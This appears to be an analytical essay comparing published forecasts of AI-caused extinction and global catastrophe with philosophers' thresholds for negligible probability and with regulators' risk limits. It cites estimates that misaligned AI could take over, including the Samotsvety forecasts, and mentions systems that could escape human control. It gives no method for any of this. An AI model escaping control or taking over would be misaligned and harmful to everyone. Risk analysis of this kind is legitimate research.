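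The groups were much closer over a longer period. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the death of half of humanity and a severe fall in well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The sceptics expected some people to survive almost anything. They gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, about eight times their figure for existential catastrophe.

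Many of the sceptics thought their own forecasts were worryingly high. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another called the overall risk "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes". A third thought governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die as they would to a 25% chance. The organisers had picked these people for their low estimates, so someone who gives a probability of 0.1% does not necessarily regard the danger as negligible.

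### A group of skilled forecasters with a high estimate

Samotsvety is a small forecasting team that has recruited people with strong forecasting records. A few of its members are superforecasters. In 2022, eleven members estimated the probability that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came first. Their answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The team dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds, which gave a combined estimate of 25%.

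Humanity might survive an AI takeover. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has guessed that humanity would die out within 300 years in about a quarter of takeovers. On that assumption, a 25% chance of takeover implies about a 6% chance of extinction, with some of that risk falling after 2100. This is still 16 times the superforecasters' median. The same fraction reduces the 3% takeover estimate from Samotsvety's least worried member to a 0.75% chance of extinction, about twice that median.

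Samotsvety had closer ties to effective altruism than the superforecasters did, which might explain some of the difference. The team tried to correct for this by separately combining the answers of five members who had not been highly engaged in the movement before they joined. The result was 14%, lower than 25% but still far above the superforecasters' figures. Most members had also read at least part of a long report on how power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and discussed it over several weeks. The reading and discussion may have made them better informed than the average tournament participant, or biased them all in the same direction.

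The eleven forecasters talk to each other every week, so their estimates are not independent, and their 25% should count for less than the size of the group suggests. But their forecasting record rules out the simplest reading of the tournament, which is that good forecasters consider the risk from AI tiny and only enthusiasts disagree.

### The expert panel in 2026

The tournament is now four years old. The Forecasting Research Institute has since started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both the experts and the superforecasters expected a larger effect from AI than they had nine months earlier.

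In the panel's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, participants estimated the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe, again meaning the death of over 10% of humanity, in two scenarios. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians as 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 for the slow scenario, and 1%, 5% and 10% by the same years for the rapid one. When not asked to assume either scenario, the experts gave 0.3%, 2% and 5%.

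The experts' estimate for the century depended heavily on what they assumed about the next four years. Those who wrote explanations mostly agreed that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach 10% of humanity, because some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules first.

The overall figure of 5% by 2100 is less than half of the 12% that AI experts gave for a global catastrophe in the 2022 tournament. This doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the new panel includes different people from a wider range of fields. But even after four years of rapid AI progress, this broader panel did not give much higher figures.

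The institute's summary of the wave doesn't give the superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe, so it doesn't show whether they have changed their minds about that risk since 2022. It gives their median only for a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. They put that at 70%, above the experts' 62%, although in the tournament they had been far less worried than experts about the largest AI disasters. Someone can expect an accident that kills 50 people and still think extinction almost impossible.

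### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also began publishing forecasts by AI models, in a dashboard called the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*. Each week, several leading language models search the web, read sources, and give probabilities with a short explanation. The headline figure is the median of their answers. The dashboard launched with four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic.

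Like the panel, AIRO estimates the probability of a global catastrophe from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports its first forecasts: 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2100 figure is almost the same as the AI experts' 12% in 2022 and more than twice the panel's 5%. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. This range is narrower than those of the human forecasters, but four models from only two companies were unlikely to differ widely.

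The institute argues that these forecasts should be taken seriously because a model matched superforecasters on the institute's test of forecasting accuracy in July 2026. Such a test can only include questions whose answers arrive soon enough to score, so it has the same limitation as the superforecasters' record. The models also have access to the published human estimates, so their agreement with some of those estimates isn't independent support.

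Neither the panel nor AIRO gives a probability of extinction, but the tournament results can be used to estimate one roughly. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 18% of their median for global catastrophe, and the AI experts' was 25% of theirs. The table shows the 2026 figures multiplied by each percentage. This assumes that the ratio between the two probabilities is the same for the people and models of 2026 as it was for the participants of 2022, which nobody has checked.

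| Forecast for 2100 | Global catastrophe from AI | Rough translation into extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, slow progress | 2% | 0.4% to 0.5% |
| Expert panel, overall | 5% | 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Expert panel, rapid progress | 10% | 1.8% to 2.5% |
| AIRO | 12.3% | 2.2% to 3.1% |

Even with slow progress, the translated figure is about the same as the superforecasters' 0.38%.

The same percentages would give far too high an answer for 2030. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 was only 1% of their median for catastrophe, and the AI experts' was about 6%. The participants evidently thought AI might soon be able to kill very many people but would take much longer to become able to kill everyone. With these lower percentages, the panel's 0.3% becomes roughly 0.003% to 0.017%, and AIRO's 0.47% becomes 0.005% to 0.027%. The lowest of these, about 1 in 33,000,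 is still 30 times the superforecasters' 2022 estimate of one in a million.

The largest collection of answers from AI models is about yet another outcome, extinction or similar disempowerment at any time. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the 2023 survey's question on this outcome to 241 models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, twice the researchers' 5%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8% for the models, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers.

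The models' answers include almost none of the extremely low figures that some human forecasters gave, but this is only weak evidence against those figures. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect an average of what people have written, modified by the companies' later training. A model trained on many articles quoting 5%, 10% and 20% is unlikely to produce one in a million. However, more expensive models produced higher figures, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, which simple averaging doesn't obviously explain. Kauk suggests testing whether models would still give such answers if developers excluded the published estimates from the training data.

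## Which cutoffs have philosophers proposed, and which estimates fall below them?

In 1713, Jacob Bernoulli, a founder of probability theory, asked how probable a claim must be to count as morally certain, meaning certain enough to act on. According to *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026), he thought 0.99 or 0.999 might do and suggested that magistrates should set the level. Someone who adopts 0.99 ignores anything less likely than 1%, including the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction from AI by 2100. Adopting 0.999 lowers the cutoff to 0.1%, and the superforecasters' estimate is almost four times that. But a magistrate's mistake usually harms only a few people, so a standard that suits a court may be far too lax for a decision that could kill everyone.

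Barrington lists 21 works, published between 1738 and 2019, that endorse ignoring small probabilities in some form. Four of their authors, Buffon, Condorcet, Borel and Monton, proposed numerical cutoffs.

### Buffon and the fear of death

Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon, a French naturalist, based his cutoff on people's fear of death. He explained it in a work of 1777, which Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010) translate in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon’s ‘Essays on Moral Arithmetic’*. He thought that nothing affects people more than this fear, so if a chance of dying is too small to frighten anyone, an equal chance of anything else is too small to care about. His mortality tables implied odds of 10,189 to 1 that a man of 56 would live through the next day. Men of that age have experience and sound judgement, yet a healthy one doesn't worry that he will die within 24 hours. Buffon rounded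 the figure to 1 in 10,000 and concluded that people should treat any probability that small as zero.

Buffon applied the rule to hopes as well as fears. On this view, a man who holds one ticket in a lottery with 10,000 blanks and one prize has no reason to hope. Buffon wrote that if the man bought a ticket every day, one could bet him at even odds that he would die before he won.

Buffon sent the argument to the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, Jacob's nephew, who liked the method but disputed the number. Mortality tables include people who are already ill and do fear death. A healthy man's risk is lower, so Bernoulli thought the cutoff should be something more like 1 in 100,000. Buffon admitted that the odds for a healthy man might be a little longer than 10,000 to 1, but saw hardly any need to go as far as Bernoulli did. None of the AI estimates compared below lies between these two numbers,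 so the choice of cutoff doesn't affect how they are classified. However, medicine has since made sudden death at 56 several times rarer, which would lower the cutoff under Buffon's method, and it would be odd if better medicine had made it irrational to ignore a 1 in 10,000 chance of something else.

The historian Edward Gibbon agreed that people don't fear dying within the day, but in *Memoirs of My Life and Writings* he called this the result of "thoughtlessness, rather than of reflection". He imagined a public lottery to choose someone for immediate death, with our name on one of 10,000 tickets, and asked whether we would be completely at ease. Most people would not be. A 0.38% chance of extinction would be like a lottery in which 38 of the 10,000 tickets kill everyone.

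Buffon had noticed a related difficulty. A man who accepts a large sum from a friend for safekeeping will write a note about it the same day, in case he dies. Buffon's explanation was that the man writes it out of honesty, to reassure the owner, and not because he fears death. But the note would reassure the owner only if the chance of a sudden death were worth guarding against. People often guard against chances this small when doing so takes little effort and someone else would bear the loss.

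### From Condorcet to Monton

The Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician and younger contemporary of Buffon, based his cutoff on the difference between two risks of death instead of a single risk. A man of 47 is slightly more likely to die in the next 24 hours than a man of 37, by 1 in 144,768 on Condorcet's estimate, and nobody worries about the difference. *On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables*, an old actuarial text, remarks that Condorcet had "of course obtained a very different result" from Buffon's and calls any such fraction arbitrary. It suggests that each man might usefully work out which risks his own temperament lets him disregard.

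The French mathematician Émile Borel thought the cutoff should depend on the scale of the question. *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* gives his final classification, from 1939, in which a probability of one in a million is negligible on the human scale, one in a quadrillion (10^15) on the terrestrial scale, and one in 10^50 on the cosmic scale. In a popular book of 1943, he justified the human figure with the example of Paris traffic. A resident had about a one-in-a-million chance of dying in an accident on any given day, and would seem mad to stay at home to avoid it. He got the terrestrial figure by dividing the human one by roughly the number of people on Earth, since an event with a negligible chance of happening to any one person may still happen to somebody.

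Extinction seems to belong on Borel's terrestrial scale because it concerns the whole of humanity. However, he used a smaller number there because billions of people each have their own chance of an accident, while extinction is a single event that they all share. He was also mainly interested in what people can safely predict. Cournot, an earlier French mathematician, had argued that we can apply probability theory to the real world only if we declare that events of vanishingly small probability won't happen. Someone can accept that rule for predictions and still buy insurance against an unlikely loss.

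In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton sets his cutoff at 5 in 10^16, or 1 in 2 quadrillion, slightly more than the probability that a fair coin lands heads 51 times in a row. He doesn't think everyone must use that number, and calls the right cutoff "subjective within reason".

The St. Petersburg game, for which Nicolaus Bernoulli, another member of the family, first proposed ignoring small probabilities, illustrates the gap between Buffon's and Monton's cutoffs. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. In Buffon's version, the prize is 1 écu if this happens on the first toss, 2 on the second, 4 on the third, and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds half an écu to the expected prize, so the total is infinite, although nobody would pay much to play. With Buffon's cutoff, only the first 13 tosses count, and the game is worth 6.5 écus. With Monton's, the first 50 count,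 and it is worth 25 écus. Buffon had a child play 2,048 times, and the average prize was 4.91 écus.

The philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith argues in "Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?" (2014) that for any gamble in any decision an agent faces, there is some probability below which the agent need not consider an outcome, but he gives no number. He compares this to engineering tolerances. Nobody can cut a metal rod to exactly one metre, so a sensible order says how large an error is acceptable, which depends on what the rod is for. His rule is only a permission, so an agent who still considers the small probabilities makes no mistake. Borel similarly thought the cutoff depends on circumstances. In a passage from the 1943 book that *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016) quotes, he sets out to determine which probabilities are negligible "under certain circumstances".

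Smith's view alone therefore can't settle whether a 0.38% chance of extinction is negligible. Someone who uses it to argue that the chance is negligible has to explain why the tolerance for this decision should be wide enough to ignore 0.38%, when engineers normally allow a smaller error if a failure would kill more people.

### The estimates beside the cutoffs

The table divides each estimate by each cutoff, so a number below 1 means the estimate is small enough to ignore by that standard. The estimates are for extinction, except Thorstad's, which is for "doom".

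| Estimate for AI | Buffon (1 in 10,000) | Condorcet (1 in 144,768) | Borel, human scale (1 in a million) | Monton (1 in 2 quadrillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, within a decade: over 10% | over 1,000 | over 14,000 | over 100,000 | over 200 trillion |
| AI experts, by 2100: 3% | 300 | 4,300 | 30,000 | 60 trillion |
| Superforecasters, by 2100: 0.38% | 38 | 550 | 3,800 | 7.6 trillion |
| Superforecasters best at predicting others, by 2100: 0.088% | 9 | 130 | 880 | 1.8 trillion |
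| Fodor, by 2120: 0.0005% | 0.05 | 0.7 | 5 | 10 billion |
| Superforecasters, by 2030: 0.0001% | 0.01 | 0.14 | 1 | 2 billion |
| Thorstad, by 2070: 0.00002% | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 400 million |
| Seven tournament participants, by 2100: zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The medians for 2100 are well above every cutoff in the table. Even one-thirtieth of the superforecasters' 0.38% would be slightly above Buffon's cutoff, the highest of the four. Whether the lower estimates count as negligible depends on the cutoff. Thorstad's estimate is 500 times smaller than Buffon's cutoff but 400 million times larger than Monton's.

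Of the superforecasters' answers for 2100, only the zeros fall below Monton's cutoff. The highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. Since the highest was at least the median of 0.38%, the lowest nonzero answer was at least about 1 in 26 trillion, which is some 75 times Monton's cutoff.

The philosopher Petra Kosonen, who has written at length on ignoring small probabilities, similarly notes in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* that Ord put the existential risk from AI over the next century at 1 in 10, above any reasonable cutoff. Existential catastrophe includes outcomes other than extinction, but even if extinction made up only a hundredth of that risk, its probability would be 1 in 1,000, ten times Buffon's cutoff.

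### A decade, a year or a day?

Those comparisons use the whole period that each estimate covers. Shorter periods give very different results.

| Estimate of extinction from AI | Whole period | Average year | Average day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% within a decade | 1 in 10 | 1 in 95 | 1 in 35,000 |
| 3% by 2100 | 1 in 33 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 940,000 |
| 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 263 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 7.5 million |

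A 10% chance of extinction within a decade falls below Buffon's cutoff of 1 in 10,000 when converted to a daily risk, and the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate falls below it when converted to an annual risk. Anyone who applied the cutoff separately to each day could ignore a hazard with a 31% chance of killing everyone within ten years and a 94% chance within 78.

Buffon's own example has the same problem. A man of 56 may be right not to worry about dying today, but a daily chance of 1 in 10,190 comes to about 3.5% over a year, and he would be foolish to ignore that when deciding whether to make a will. Buffon took a probability that people ignore for one day and made it the cutoff for risks over any period.

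Kosonen gives the example of a catastrophe between 13:00 and 14:00 on 4 January 2055. The probability of a catastrophe in that hour might be tiny, and so might the probability for the next hour, but she says it would be "mad" to ignore a high total risk for that reason. Monton's cutoff of 1 in 2 quadrillion is so low that dividing a risk into short periods hardly helps to bring it below the cutoff. For a 0.38% risk by 2100, the periods would have to be shorter than a third of a millisecond.

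People making a decision about AI should estimate the chance of extinction over the whole period in which the decision affects it. If a government allows a company to build a system that could escape human control, it may be unable to withdraw the permission the next day, so it should consider all the years in which that system, or others built with its help, could cause extinction. For most policies this means decades. A day or a year is reasonable only for a choice that people can reverse, and even then somebody has to track the total risk, which could become unacceptable after a long series of choices that were each acceptable.

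### When is a risk too small to complain about?

Someone might accept that a 0.38% risk is large enough to count in a decision and still doubt that imposing it wrongs anyone. Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Each person objects on their own behalf, and small objections from many people don't add up to a large one.

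Contractualists disagree about how to handle risk. Suppose an act will almost certainly kill someone, but nobody knows whom. Under ex post contractualism, the future victim has a complaint with the full weight of a death. Under ex ante contractualism, which Johann Frick defends in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015), complaints depend on people's prospects before the act, so each person discounts the harm by their chance of suffering it.

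Frick imagines a million children who will die of a virus unless they get one of two vaccines. The first would save them all but leave each with a lasting disability. The second would give each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of death. About a thousand children would die with the second vaccine, and they would have the strongest complaints in the ex post version. Frick thinks we may choose the second vaccine anyway, because it gives every child better prospects. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is nearly four times each child's risk of death, and each child takes that risk in exchange for a large personal benefit. Whether AI offers everyone a benefit that large is a separate question, and the answer may differ between a healthy child and a dying adult.

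For smaller benefits, everyday risks are a better guide. Decision analysts measure these in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. Extinction would kill everyone alive, so the superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 is 3,800 micromorts per person, or about 49 a year. Hubinger's minimum is 100,000 within a decade, or about 29 a day. The superforecasters' figure for 2030 is one micromort. Thorstad's is a fifth of a micromort by 2070, roughly the risk of dying on a fifty-mile drive.

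Drivers endanger pedestrians for benefits as small as a quicker trip to the shops. In the United States, vehicles kill roughly 7,000 pedestrians a year, or about 20 micromorts per resident. The superforecasters' average for AI is about two and a half times that. However, around 230 million drivers share responsibility for the pedestrian deaths, so a typical driver imposes about a ten-millionth of a micromort a year on each other resident. If five AI companies shared the superforecasters' risk equally, each would impose about 10 micromorts a year on every person alive, a hundred million times as much as a typical driver does. Our tolerance of careful drivers doesn't justify tolerating a risk of this size. Even on Thorstad's figure, each company would impose thousands of times as much risk on a stranger as a driver does, although the stranger's complaint would still be trivial in absolute terms.

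Ex ante contractualism also leaves out much of what makes extinction bad. The food additive in the earlier example and a machine with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone at once would give each person the same complaint, a risk of one micromort, although only the machine threatens the species. On most versions of the theory, people who would never be born because of extinction have no complaint. Frick doesn't think morality consists only of individual complaints.

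### The case against any cutoff

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), lists ignoring small chances among the common mistakes in moral arithmetic. He accepts that we can usually ignore a very small chance, but not when the act might affect very many people or when people will take the chance very many times, because the large number roughly offsets the small chance. Designers of nuclear reactors, for instance, can't dismiss a one-in-a-million daily chance that a component fails, because a reactor has many components and runs for many days, and a failure could kill a great many people.

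Parfit's reasoning yields a numerical cutoff if we assume that a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person is just small enough to ignore, and that the cutoff shrinks in proportion to the number of people at risk. A chance of killing 8 billion people would then have to be below about 1 in 8 quadrillion, which is a quarter of Monton's cutoff. The superforecasters' figure for 2030 looks negligible on Borel's human scale, but it is 8 billion times larger than the Parfit-based cutoff.

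Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson object to cutoffs of every size in "Against the De Minimis Principle" (2020). Anyone who applies a cutoff has to decide what counts as one risk. If they consider each detailed possibility separately, they may ignore a certain death, because it could happen in a vast number of ways, each extremely improbable. They could avoid this by adding up the probabilities of all the ways the harm could happen, but ordinary people don't have the information or the time to do so, and cutoffs were appealing largely because they would save people that effort.

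An assessor of AI risk could easily make this mistake. If there were 39 distinct and equally likely ways in which AI might kill everyone, with a combined probability of 0.38%, each would have a probability slightly below 1 in 10,000. An assessor who applied Buffon's cutoff to each scenario separately would dismiss all 39 and report that there was nothing to worry about.

Cutoffs can also conflict with precautions that hardly anyone considers irrational. In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) finds it hard to construct a view that undermines the case for work on the long-term future without also undermining the case for wearing seat belts, voting and building safer nuclear reactors. A ten-mile drive carries very roughly a 1 in 25 million chance of death. This is below the cutoffs of Buffon, Condorcet and Borel, so by their standards a driver who considers only that trip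 has no reason to fasten a seat belt. Monton's cutoff is low enough to avoid this result, since the risk is about 80 million times larger.

A cutoff low enough to avoid implying that seat belts are pointless would rule out few of the published estimates of extinction, because almost all of them are much larger than the chance of dying on a ten-mile drive.

### What defenders of cutoffs reply

The philosopher Martin Smith, who did not make the argument about engineering tolerances, says that when deciding whether to make a short, familiar drive, he would not seriously consider the chance of causing a fatal accident. He thinks an accident is possible but too unlikely to factor in. People could hardly make decisions if they had to consider everything that might happen, and a theory under which they may leave nothing out seems too demanding. They can still wear seat belts on this view, because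 they can adopt the habit once and stop thinking about it.

Defenders of a cutoff can also point to what happens without one. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas describe a person with one year to live. The devil offers a 99.9% chance of ten happy years instead, and the person accepts. The devil then offers a hundred years with a probability 0.1% lower, then a thousand, and so on. Each trade looks excellent because it multiplies the reward by ten and lowers the probability only slightly. After 50,000 trades, the chance of getting anything is about 1 in 5 sextillion (5 × 10^21), and the person almost certainly dies at once. Beckstead and Thomas call it reckless to accept every trade and timid to refuse one, and they find serious problems with both.

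A cutoff does stop the trades eventually. Buffon's would allow 9,205 and forbid the next, and Monton's would allow about 35,000. By the time either forbids a trade, the person has given up a guaranteed year of life for a chance of 1 in 10,000 or worse. The last permitted trade and the first forbidden one are almost identical, which makes it hard to believe that anything important changes between them. A defender might reply that the cutoff is vague, like the boundary between a hill and a mountain. That makes the sudden change easier to accept, but it doesn't explain why the earlier trades were sensible.

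Tail discounting, one way of ignoring small probabilities, answers the objection about dividing up outcomes. It ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the two ends, up to the cutoff. Dividing the century into days doesn't change this order much, so it no longer makes the risk disappear. Pruss (2022) proposes a rule of this sort and thinks it can also answer what he considers the biggest objection to ignoring small probabilities, that they add up over a long enough run.

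Tail discounting may not justify ignoring the risk of extinction. Kosonen points out that extinction is probably not at the end of the ranking, because some possible futures are worse, such as one in which suffering outweighs everything good in the world. If these worse futures are together probable enough, they make up the part of the ranking that the rule ignores, and near-term extinction counts in full however unlikely it is. A series of offers can also lead someone who follows the rule to pay for something they could have kept for free, which philosophers usually take as a sign of irrationality.

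In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that no repair will fully succeed. He proves that any rule limiting the influence of small probabilities in every case must give up at least one of three very plausible principles. The first forbids preferences that run in a circle, the second requires a minimal preference for obviously better gambles, and the third says that any outcome could be better or worse than it is. He suggests that rationality may allow us to have no settled preference between a sure good and a tiny chance of an enormous one. On that view, people don't have to gamble on tiny probabilities, but they can't use a cutoff to show that others are irrational to take them seriously.

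Defenders of cutoffs sometimes reply that the objections rest on unreliable intuitions. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an online essay that tries to defend cutoffs against Beckstead and Thomas, says that people have no good intuitions about very large or very small numbers in the abstract. This is probably true, but it weakens Buffon's argument as much as those of his critics, because he started from a probability that people don't feel.

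A better defence is that we can't estimate very small probabilities well enough to use them. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that the limits of our evidence can be a good reason to round such probabilities down to zero. If nobody can tell whether a mugger's chance of keeping a promise is 1 in 10^20 or 1 in 10^40, multiplying that chance by the size of the promise gives a result that depends almost entirely on a guess. The same defence would justify ignoring the difference between a one-in-a-billion and a one-in-a-trillion estimate of extinction from AI. To dismiss 0.38% this way, we would need a reason to think the evidence can't distinguish it from zero, and most of the forecasters who looked at that evidence gave answers well above one in a million.

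## How do the estimates compare with the risk limits regulators use?

Regulators set a level of risk below which they stop asking for improvements, though they seldom declare the probability to be zero. They also set a higher level above which they won't let an activity continue. Some of these levels are for a year, others for a lifetime or an hour of flight, so comparing them with the AI estimates requires converting them to the same time period first.

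### The main limits

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates dangers from work. Its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sorts risks into three regions. HSE considers risks in the top region unacceptable whatever the activity's benefits. Risks in the bottom region are "broadly acceptable", comparable to those people regard as trivial in daily life. Risks in the middle region are tolerable, meaning that people put up with them for the sake of a benefit.

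Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) puts the lower boundary of tolerable risk at a one-in-a-million chance of death per year for any individual. The upper boundary is 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, on whom others impose the risk "in the wider interest of society". HSE considers one in a million extremely small beside the background risk of death, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. People also accept similar risks from using gas and electricity. HSE says these figures are guidelines and shouldn't be applied rigidly.

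The numbers are 25 years old but still current. HSE first developed the approach for nuclear power, and most of the approach's critics are now in that industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce complained in its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that companies and regulators apply it too cautiously. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government kept the framework but promised that a panel would define its terms for the nuclear industry by June. Those definitions were over 90 days late at the end of September, according to Wangmo's *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026). The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has drafted new guidance for its inspectors, and its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* repeats HSE's figures. ONR planned to publish the final version in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public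 invited to shape new regulatory principles for future* (2026).

American chemical regulators often use a benchmark of a one-in-a-million chance of cancer over a lifetime. The Food and Drug Administration chose this level in the 1970s for traces of cancer-causing animal drugs in food. The Environmental Protection Agency starts from it when setting clean-up targets for contaminated land, but accepts lifetime risks of up to about 1 in 10,000. Spread over 70 years, a one-in-a-million lifetime risk is 1 in 70 million a year, 70 times stricter than HSE's level of one in a million a year. The American benchmark also includes cancers that people survive.

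Under a 1986 policy, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wants a reactor accident to add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of prompt death from other accidents, and no more than 0.1% to the local risk of fatal cancer. Accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year at the time, so the goal for prompt deaths came to about 1 in 2 million a year. The policy was never a binding rule, but in 1990 the commissioners told their staff to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough" (NRC, 1998). The goals may change, as courts, legislators and the executive have prompted a rewrite of the American licensing rules, according to *Nuclear power's new rule book* (Joslin, Rowell and colleagues, 2026).

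For large airliners, American and European regulators require each failure that would cause a catastrophe to have an average probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight hour. They started from a record of roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of accidents due to faults in the aircraft's systems. They wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of 1 in 10 million per flight hour for all such faults together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failures and divided this limit equally among them.

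### The estimates beside the limits

The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by the end of 2100 is about 4.9 in 100,000 a year if the risk is spread evenly over the 78 years. This annual risk is the same for each person as for humanity as a whole. It is 49 times HSE's broadly acceptable level and about half its limit for the public.

| Estimate for AI | Average annual risk | Multiple of the broadly acceptable level (1 in a million) | Multiple of the limit for the public (1 in 10,000) |
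|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, within a decade: over 10% | over 1 in 95 | over 10,000 | over 100 |
| AI experts, by 2100: 3% | 1 in 2,600 | 390 | 3.9 |
| Superforecasters, by 2100: 0.38% | 1 in 20,000 | 49 | 0.49 |
| Superforecasters best at predicting others, by 2100: 0.088% | 1 in 89,000 | 11 | 0.11 |
| Superforecasters, by 2030: 0.0001% | 1 in 8 million | 0.13 | 0.0013 |
| Fodor, by 2120: 0.0005% | 1 in 20 million | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
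| Thorstad, by 2070 ("doom"): 0.00002% | 1 in 245 million | 0.004 | 0.00004 |

Over 78 years, HSE's two boundaries correspond to total probabilities of 0.0078% and 0.78%. An estimate for 2100 between those figures falls in the tolerable region. The 2026 expert panel's forecast translates roughly into a 0.9% to 1.3% probability of extinction, just above the 0.78% limit for the public. If progress is slow, the corresponding probability is 0.4% to 0.5%, which is below the limit.

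According to HSE, 1 in 21,438 British construction workers died in accidents at work in 1999/2000. The superforecasters' median estimate implies that AI exposes everyone alive to about the same yearly risk of death.

The superforecasters expected the risk to rise, so their yearly figure is in the broadly acceptable region up to 2030 and in the tolerable region after that. If the whole 0.38% instead fell within a single decade, the yearly risk in that decade would be almost four times the limit for the public. ONR tells its inspectors not to accept a safety argument that relies solely on averaging a risk over a longer period.

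The American benchmarks are harder to meet. For a child who faces the full 0.38%, the risk is 3,800 times the one-in-a-million lifetime level for cancer and 38 times the highest risk normally accepted at a contaminated site. Even the superforecasters' figure for 2030 would reach the one-in-a-million lifetime level in eight years. As a yearly average, their figure for 2100 is about 100 times the NRC's goal for prompt deaths, and their figure for 2030 is a quarter of that goal.

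The comparison with aviation limits is less clear. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 is about 5.6 in a billion per hour, at 8,766 hours a year. This is more than five times the limit for a single catastrophic failure but well under the limit of 100 in a billion for all of an aircraft's systems together. The AI experts' 3%, or 45 in a billion per hour, is also under the larger limit, and Hubinger's minimum is 12 times that limit. But passengers face this risk only while flying. Someone who flies for 100 hours a year in aircraft that only just meet the larger limit has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying from a system fault, a fifth of the superforecasters' annual figure for AI.

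### Limits on accidents that kill many people

A thousand accidents that each kill one person may give each person the same individual risk as one accident that kills a thousand. Many regulators treat the large accident as worse, so they also limit societal risk. Engineers show this risk on a graph that gives, for each number of deaths, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least that many people. The limit is a line that slopes downwards on this graph, because regulators set a lower maximum frequency for accidents that kill more people.

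HSE gives one point on such a line. It considers the risk from a major industrial site intolerable if the estimated chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a cluster of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after safety improvements.

If the limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 or more people were applied unchanged to extinction, the superforecasters' estimate of 1 in 20,000 would meet it and the AI experts' 1 in 2,600 would not. That would treat the death of everyone as no worse than the death of 50. The simplest correction is to tighten the limit in proportion to the number of deaths, so that an accident that kills ten times as many people may happen only a tenth as often. Eight billion is 160 million times 50, so the limit for extinction becomes 1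 in 5,000 divided by 160 million, which is 1 in 800 billion a year, or roughly 1 in 10^12.

Even very low estimates exceed the limit. The superforecasters' 0.38% is 39 million times the limit, their figure for 2030 is 100,000 times it, and Thorstad's estimate is over 3,000 times it. An estimate for 2100 would have to be below about 1 in 10 billion to fall within the limit. In the 2022 tournament, only the seven participants who answered zero and a very few others could have given an estimate that low.

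There are good reasons to doubt this extension, however, because HSE's criterion is for a single site, and HSE warns that it may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. Britain has had about 1,400 major hazard sites. If each only just met the limit, and each accident killed exactly 50 people, there would be an accident every three or four years on average, and an average of 14 deaths a year. In a population of 60 million, each person's risk would be about 1 in 4 million a year. Allowing everyone in the world the same risk from AI gives a limit about 200,000 times looser than 1 in 800 billion. The superforecasters' figure for 2030 and Thorstad's estimate are well below this limit. The 0.38% is still about 200 times too high, even though this limit gives no extra weight to everyone dying at once.

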